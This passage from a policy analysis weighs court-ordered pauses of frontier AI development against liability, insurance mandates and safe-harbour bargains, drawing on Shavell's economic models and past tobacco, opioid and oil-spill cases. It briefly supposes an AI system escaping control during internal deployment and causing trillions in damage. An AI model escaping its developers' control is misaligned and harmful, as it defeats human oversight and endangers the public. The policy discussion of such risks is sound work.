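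A freeze at each company's current level would also preserve the companies' current ranking. The leader could keep selling the best model while its competitors could not legally catch up, which would be an odd result under a law against unfair competition.

### How far would an order reach?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California. A court there can issue orders covering their conduct elsewhere, so moving a training run to Texas would not necessarily avoid an order. The companies would reply that California law generally applies to conduct in California, and that the Constitution limits a state's power over business in other states. The nonprofits' best answer is that engineers and executives in the San Francisco area make the important decisions.

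Florida is in a weaker position. Altman lives in California, as Florida Attorney General Uthmeier acknowledged in the June complaint. The consumer law Uthmeier cites provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the one he seeks would have force outside Florida. A Florida judge could perhaps block a new model in the state, as Italy's regulator once blocked ChatGPT in Italy, but probably could not stop OpenAI from training it.

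Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers are not parties to the case, so they could keep developing AI. A freeze during a two-year trial could use up the American lead over China.

### What earlier suits stopped

*The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, Politico, 2026) compares the suits against AI companies to those against cigarette makers. The table includes the tobacco suits and other attempts to use the courts against a dangerous product or activity.

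| Dispute | Result | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1994–1998 | 46 states settled for about $206 billion and limits on advertising | Cigarette sales |
| Lead paint in California, 2000–2019 | Three companies paid $305 million | Nothing; regulators had banned the paint for homes in 1978 |
| Power plant emissions, 2004–2011 | The US Supreme Court rejected a request for court-ordered caps | Emissions |
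| Opioids, from 2014 | Settlements worth more than $50 billion; Johnson & Johnson stopped selling opioids in the US | Legal prescriptions |
| Wilsonville landfill, 1977–1981 | The court closed the site | Other landfills |
| Altered bacteria, 1983–1985 | The courts stopped one field test | Other research |

The suits against whole industries mostly produced money and rules about marketing, and even the money was sometimes hard to win in court. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over opioids, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2021, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products.

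The climate case resembles the nonprofits' suit most closely. Several states and New York City asked a court to cap carbon dioxide emissions from five power companies and lower the caps every year. The Supreme Court held that Congress had given the job of regulating those emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it noted that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources. No federal agency has a similar job for AI, so the ruling doesn't block the nonprofits' suit, but its point about expertise still applies.

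In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from releasing bacteria they had altered to protect potatoes from frost, because the National Institutes of Health had approved the field test without a proper environmental review. An appeals court upheld that order but lifted a wider ban on approvals for similar tests. The scientists planted their potatoes in 1987. The court delayed the research by about three years, but its order covered only one experiment and was based on the lack of a proper review. Private AI companies don't need a federal approval that a judge could find defective.

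Most of the large suits ended in settlements, and settlements may be the most likely way for the AI suits to affect development. A company might agree to let outside evaluators approve new models to end the case. If a judge made that agreement a court order, the company could no longer change it alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their own safety policies. Florida may be difficult to settle with, since it is one of two states that rejected an $18 billion deal with Meta over child safety, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

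A joint settlement would carry its own risk. In September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies have a good defence to such a claim if they are obeying an order they opposed, but a weaker one if they negotiated a shared slowdown with friendly plaintiffs.

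### A judge's pause or a lawmaker's?

A judge can in principle act sooner than Congress, because a temporary order can come within days of a request. But about three months of Florida's case went to the question of which court should hear it, and the state's request for a halt went undecided for at least six weeks. The companies would also appeal any order immediately. A final order after a trial would probably take years, by which time "current" models would be several generations old.

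A statute could cover every developer above a threshold, including companies that don't exist yet, and fund inspectors to enforce it. The nonprofits' order would cover only the five defendants, and the judge would depend on their reports, the plaintiffs' complaints and any court-appointed experts. Ten courts are handling the state and nonprofit cases, so OpenAI could face conflicting orders about the same model.

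Lawmakers can write the conditions for ending a pause in advance, though a president could manipulate the conditions in the Sanders bill. A court order is easier to adjust, because a company can ask the judge to change or lift it when the facts change, and an appeals court can overturn it. But the judge would need a way to decide when it was safe to continue. The eight states would let OpenAI build self-improving models once it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, but researchers have no agreed test for that.

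## Do liability and a pause compete or work together?

A judge who refuses to pause AI development can still order a developer to pay for harm it later causes. Economists have long compared these two ways of controlling risk in other industries, one acting before harm occurs and the other after. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) listed four factors that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

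Shavell was writing about safety rules, and a pause is much blunter. A dairy can keep operating under a rule about pasteurising milk, but a pause requires a developer to stop. His four questions still help because their answers differ for different kinds of AI harm.

### Three kinds of harm

Four considerations favour liability over regulation when a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The developer has the test results and can change the model quickly, while a government official knows almost nothing about that kind of conversation. A frontier developer could easily pay a claim for a few million dollars. The victim knows which chatbot gave the advice and can sue, although a small loss may not be worth a lawyer's time. Liability is also fairly cheap to run, because courts get involved only after an injury, while a regulator has to check products that never hurt anyone.

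A large cyberattack is a harder case. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down hospitals and banks, doing $20 billion of damage. The developer knows most about the model, but intelligence agencies may know more about the attackers and weak points in the networks. A startup could not pay $20 billion, though a large developer could. The victims might never find out which model the attackers used. OpenAI took until 20 July to link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Inspecting a handful of developers before they release models would also probably cost less than thousands of lawsuits over one attack.

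Suppose a developer loses control of an AI system and it does $5 trillion of damage. The developer could not pay, and there might be no working court to hear the victims' claims. Inspecting the few companies able to build such a system would be cheap compared with the possible harm, but checking that other countries comply would not be.

| Question | Ordinary chatbot harm | Large cyberattack | Loss of control |
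|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | Developer and government each know part | Nobody knows much |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes | Only a large one | No |
| Would anyone sue? | Often | Only if they can trace the attack | Perhaps nobody could |
| Which is cheaper to run? | Liability | Probably rules | Rules, apart from checks abroad |
| Better instrument | Liability | Both | Rules in advance, possibly a pause |

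People disagree most about whether officials or AI companies know more. Weil argues that officials' lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because AI companies are best placed to find safety measures, including design changes and more alignment research. This argument is convincing for chatbots but much less so for loss of control, because the developers may not know which measures would work either. The outside testers of Astra could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI gave no sign of having a better test. If neither side knows much, the choice depends on the other three questions, and for loss of control the answers to all three favour acting in advance.

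### Why most risky industries face both

In practice, governments usually combine safety rules with lawsuits. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why this can be better than relying on either. Suppose a company spends x on care, an accident would do harm h, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more. The best amount of care for society is the x that minimises

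x + p(x) · h.

A company that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is everything the company owns. In other words, it takes the right amount of care for an accident of size q · min(h, y), which may be much smaller than the real one. A developer with $500 billion and an even chance of a lawsuit would prepare for a $5 trillion disaster as if it would do $250 billion of harm, a twentieth of the true amount.

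A regulator in this model has a different problem, which is that it can't tell which companies are dangerous, so it sets one minimum standard to suit the average risk. That standard requires too much of low-risk companies and too little of high-risk ones.

Combining the two helps with both problems. The regulator can set a lower minimum, which spares the low-risk companies, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. In Shavell's numerical example, each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and without liability the best rule requires each to spend at least $86 on care. The table shows the best minimum when victims can also sue.

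| Company's assets | Chance of a suit | Best minimum | Companies that do more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86 | None |

When companies have $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, liability is too weak to change the companies' behavior, so only the rule affects how careful they are. Loss of control is a more extreme case, since the developer in the $5 trillion example could pay at most a tenth of the harm. If the government already required the right precautions against such a disaster, adding liability would achieve nothing in the model. Liability is still worth having, though, because a real government would probably get some of the precautions wrong, and the same carelessness might also cause smaller accidents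 that a developer could pay for.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies don't about the danger. If the companies underestimate the danger, the best minimum in his $80,000 case rises from $70 to $81. If they overestimate it, the best minimum is zero, because fear of lawsuits already makes them careful enough. By the same reasoning, a government that learned from its spies that a hostile army was about to exploit AI models for cyberattacks would have a good reason to restrict the models, even if the developers were fully liable.

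### How they can get in each other's way

Liability lets each developer choose its own pace, while a pause overrides that choice. Suppose a month's delay costs any developer $50 million and a disaster would cause $20 billion of harm. A developer whose model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing the disaster faces an expected loss of $2 million, so it should release the model now. One whose model has a 1 percent chance faces an expected loss of $200 million, and should wait if another month of testing would halve the risk. Full liability would lead each developer to make the right decision. A pause would stop them both, and the first developer would get no reward for building a safer model.

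This is a good argument for liability only if developers can tell which of these positions they are in.

Liability for released products might also lead developers to keep powerful models in-house for longer. Weil includes broad internal deployment among the ways a company might test a model before release. That is a sensible way to test a chatbot, but people who fear recursive self-improvement regard internal deployment as one of the most dangerous stages. Both a pause and a liability rule would have to cover it, which negligence already does but product liability generally doesn't.

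The two policies also compete for lawmakers' time. Supporters of the Sanders bill and the AI LEAD Act will need many of the same votes in the new Congress. A company that wants neither can use one as an argument against the other, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it asked California to punish actual catastrophes instead of enforcing rules beforehand. But nobody has shown that passing a liability law makes a pause less likely. Such a law could equally get lawmakers used to the idea that AI companies should answer for the risks they create.

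Safety rules can weaken liability more directly if obeying them becomes a defence in court. Shavell says that, as a general legal principle, following safety rules does not protect a company from being sued. But Ball reports that, since the 1980s, states have created defences for companies whose products had federal approval or met federal standards. This could become a problem when a pause ends. If a new federal department approved a model that then hurt someone, the developer would show the approval to the jury. A law could treat that approval as evidence that doesn't settle the case, which is how California's SB 813 treats an audit.

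### Rules in exchange for immunity

Companies might accept stricter oversight in return for protection from lawsuits. Ball has worked out a detailed version of this bargain. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would have a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models.

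A developer would lose the protection by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the protection would never cover a model that escaped while the developer was using it internally. To stop companies from all choosing the most lenient private body, the commission could cancel that body's licence, which would immediately end the protection of every company it had certified.

The bargain therefore leaves liability's weaknesses against loss of control unchanged. Its effect on liability for chatbot harm depends largely on what counts as misuse. OpenAI has blamed misuse in its defence to the Raine family's lawsuit, and a certified developer might argue that a similar case falls within the safe harbour.

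The bargain matters most for cyberattacks. If the model's 1 percent chance of a $20 billion disaster came from criminals misusing it, a fully liable developer would spend $50 million on another month of testing to save $100 million in expected damages. A developer in the safe harbour would save nothing, so it would do the extra testing only if its private regulator insisted.

Ball suggests an optional limit that would deal with much of this problem. The full safe harbour would cover only incidents below some amount, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, the law could remove the protection entirely, or presume that the developer had been careful and let victims prove otherwise. With no protection above the limit, the developer in the example would again have $100 million to gain from testing. This limit should be part of any such bargain, because without it the safe harbour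 is most valuable to the developers whose models could do the most damage.

A private regulator could tell a developer to hold back a model but could not force it to obey, because joining is voluntary. If immunity for the model in the example is worth $200 million and delay costs $50 million a month, the developer would accept at most four months of delay to keep its immunity. If a rival's launch raised the cost of delay to $150 million a month, the developer would leave after little more than one month. Immunity can therefore persuade a developer to accept a short delay, but not a real pause. The scheme also depends on the threat of lawsuits that it removes, because a developer that did not fear being sued would have no reason to join.

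Cancelling a licence might be hard in practice. If three of the five leading developers used the same private body, the commission would have to expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure, so it might well give the private body another warning instead.

### How each can support the other

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the 2023 pause letter, saw no conflict between a pause and liability, and wanted liability rules that would outlast the pause. It asked for strict liability and for "joint and several" liability, under which a victim could collect all the damages from either the developer or the company that built the product, as long as the developer had authorised the use.

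Liability covers much of what a pause leaves out, including existing models and new ones just below a compute limit. Shavell's model suggests that lawmakers can set a more lenient limit when liability works well for models below it. For example, they might apply a pause only above 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁵ if courts reliably deterred careless use of the smaller models. Raising the limit wouldn't be safe for models whose worst accident would bankrupt the developer.

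A pause can also strengthen liability. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. Congress could go further and make any developer that trained a model during a pause strictly liable for any harm the model later caused. A victim would have to prove only that the developer broke the pause and that the model caused the harm. This would mostly deter companies that planned to sell the model. A secret model that never hurt anyone would produce no claims, so the pause would still need fines and inspectors.

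Lawsuits can also give regulators information that companies would rather keep private. In the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, cigarette makers had to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. A lawsuit over a rushed AI release could similarly uncover test results and emails about the launch date, which officials could use to decide where to set a limit. But companies often settle to keep such documents private, and a developer that expects to hand over its test results may run fewer tests. Rules that require testing would help. The Future of Life Institute wanted outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before release and developers to disclose any remaining risks, which would make that information available even without a lawsuit.

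Liability gives developers a reason to stay careful after a pause ends. Weil points out that an official approval system does little to make a company safer after approving it, and that companies have little reason to do more than the rules require. A developer that could still be sued would have a reason to keep looking for flaws after release.

### When no insurer will sell

Compulsory insurance becomes a pause if no insurer will cover a developer, which would probably happen at first. The blogger who favoured Hanson's foom liability imagined an AI that gained apparent control of several nuclear arsenals but was shut down before it hurt anyone. The blogger judged that a penalty of very roughly $10 billion would fit, and so arrived at $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is at most 3 percent of the low end of that range.

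| Outcome | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Insurers stay reluctant and court awards keep rising | 5% |
| Leaky ban | Leading developers postpone risky training, but some startups get round the rule | 55% |
| Useful delay | Insurers start selling within a year or two, and safety research grows | 10% |
| Oligopoly | Only a handful of companies can afford the cover | 10% |
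| Little effect | Companies pay for cover, or insure themselves, and carry on | 20% |

The blogger's predictions are one person's intuitions, but the reasoning is useful. Lawmakers would struggle to define which research needs insurance, much as cities struggled to decide whether Uber was a taxi company. The blogger expects a ban that some developers evade to give safety researchers an extra one to five years, but also to raise the risk that reckless developers build powerful AI first. Critics of an ordinary pause make a very similar argument.

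The useful delay is the most attractive outcome, because the pause would end gradually without an official having to end it. Insurers would at first ask for more than $10 billion for a policy. A year later they would sell one for $5 billion, and six months after that, several for $3 billion each. A $5 billion premium for $100 billion of cover implies that the insurer puts the chance of a total loss at no more than about 5 percent. Trout sees this kind of adjustment as one of the main advantages of insurance, since requirements can change as insurers become more confident about the size of the risks.

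However, insurers may refuse to sell coverage for reasons that have little to do with AI safety, such as a bad hurricane season that uses up their capital. The government would then have given them the power to stop an industry without the public debate that a pause would get. If the rule let developers insure themselves, Anthropic, with perhaps $212 billion to draw on, could show that it had $100 billion and continue, while a smaller and possibly safer competitor would have to stop.

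A pause of this kind might also be politically fragile. Ball recounts that when vaccine makers struggled to get insurance in the 1980s, Congress created the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines, so that companies could keep making them. If frontier developers couldn't get insurance, they would probably lobby for similar relief, and they would have more money to do so than the vaccine makers had.

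### Liability first, with a pause as backstop

A government could begin with liability and keep a pause in reserve. Developers would keep training and releasing models, and would pay for any harm they caused. If something happened that liability clearly couldn't handle, such as a serious escape by a model, the government would stop development until it understood the problem.

*Should BP Be Liable for Economic Losses Due to the Moratorium* (Shavell 2011) describes a case in which the United States applied both liability and a pause to offshore oil drilling. Oil companies were already strictly liable for spills when the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling platform leased by BP, exploded on 20 April 2010. The explosion caused the largest oil spill in American history. On 30 May the government halted new deepwater drilling for six months, but existing wells kept producing. A federal judge blocked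 the order on 22 June, partly because the government had not given specific evidence that so broad a halt was necessary. In July the government issued a revised order that let 12 of 33 sites continue under stricter rules, and it lifted that order on 12 October.

As a pause, this went fairly well. It ended early, and drilling resumed under stronger safety rules. But the government already knew where the wells were and had officials who understood drilling. An AI pause announced 40 days after a disaster would fail if nobody had yet located the chips, trained inspectors or written a limit that would survive a court challenge. Using a pause as a backstop therefore requires most of these preparations to be finished before anyone decides to use it.

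Somebody also has to bear the cost of the pause. One estimate put the drilling moratorium's cost to the Gulf states at $2.1 billion, and the White House thought BP should pay workers' lost wages. Shavell argues that BP should not have to pay any of the moratorium's costs. If the moratorium did more good than harm, charging BP for it would discourage useful drilling. If not, the government should bear the cost, so that it has a reason not to repeat the mistake.

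The same question would arise if an accident at OpenAI led to a pause that cost Google billions. Shavell's answer seems right for AI too. Another reason for it is that a developer that has just caused a disaster may not have enough money to compensate its victims, and paying its competitors' claims would leave the victims with less.

This sequence fails if the warning never comes or comes too late. Unlike an oil spill, an AI disaster might not leave a government in place to respond. Lawsuits are also too slow to trigger a pause, so the government would have to act on incident reports instead of waiting for verdicts. That gives companies a reason to hide incidents. If one company's accident stops everyone, its competitors have no reason to report it either. A pause that at first applied only to the company responsible would give competitors a reason to report its accidents.

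### A pause first, with liability as the condition for resuming

The government could instead stop development now and let a developer resume once it accepted strict liability and showed that it could pay damages. That would give lawmakers a clear task during the pause. Checking an insurance policy would also be easier than checking whether researchers had solved alignment.

Such a condition tests whether a developer can pay for damage, not whether its model is safe. A developer with $200 billion of cover would be allowed to train a model that might do $5 trillion of damage. The condition would also have to include a technical test, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Insurers might supply part of that test by inspecting developers before covering them, but they would have little new evidence. Claims during a pause would come only from existing models, and insurers could learn little from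 those about how the next one might fail.

If no insurer offered coverage, the pause would go on indefinitely, or lawmakers would lower the insurance requirement to let the companies restart. Congress faced a similar choice over nuclear power in 1957 and capped the industry's liability. Capping liability for AI would end the pause by giving up much of what the pause was supposed to achieve.

Liability is also harder to rely on when a pause involves other countries. A joint pause with China would have to end on terms both governments accepted, and a promise to pay damages is worth little to a foreign victim who can't enforce it. A government that wanted its companies to restart could also let them buy cheap cover from an insurer that could never pay the claims.

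Time may be the biggest problem. The EU's new product liability rules took more than four years to go from proposal to application, while the joint pause in Gan's main example holds for less than 19 months. A pause that began before the liability law existed could easily end before lawmakers finished the law. Lawmakers who want this sequence would therefore do better to start now and pass the liability law first, which is also the first step in the other sequence.
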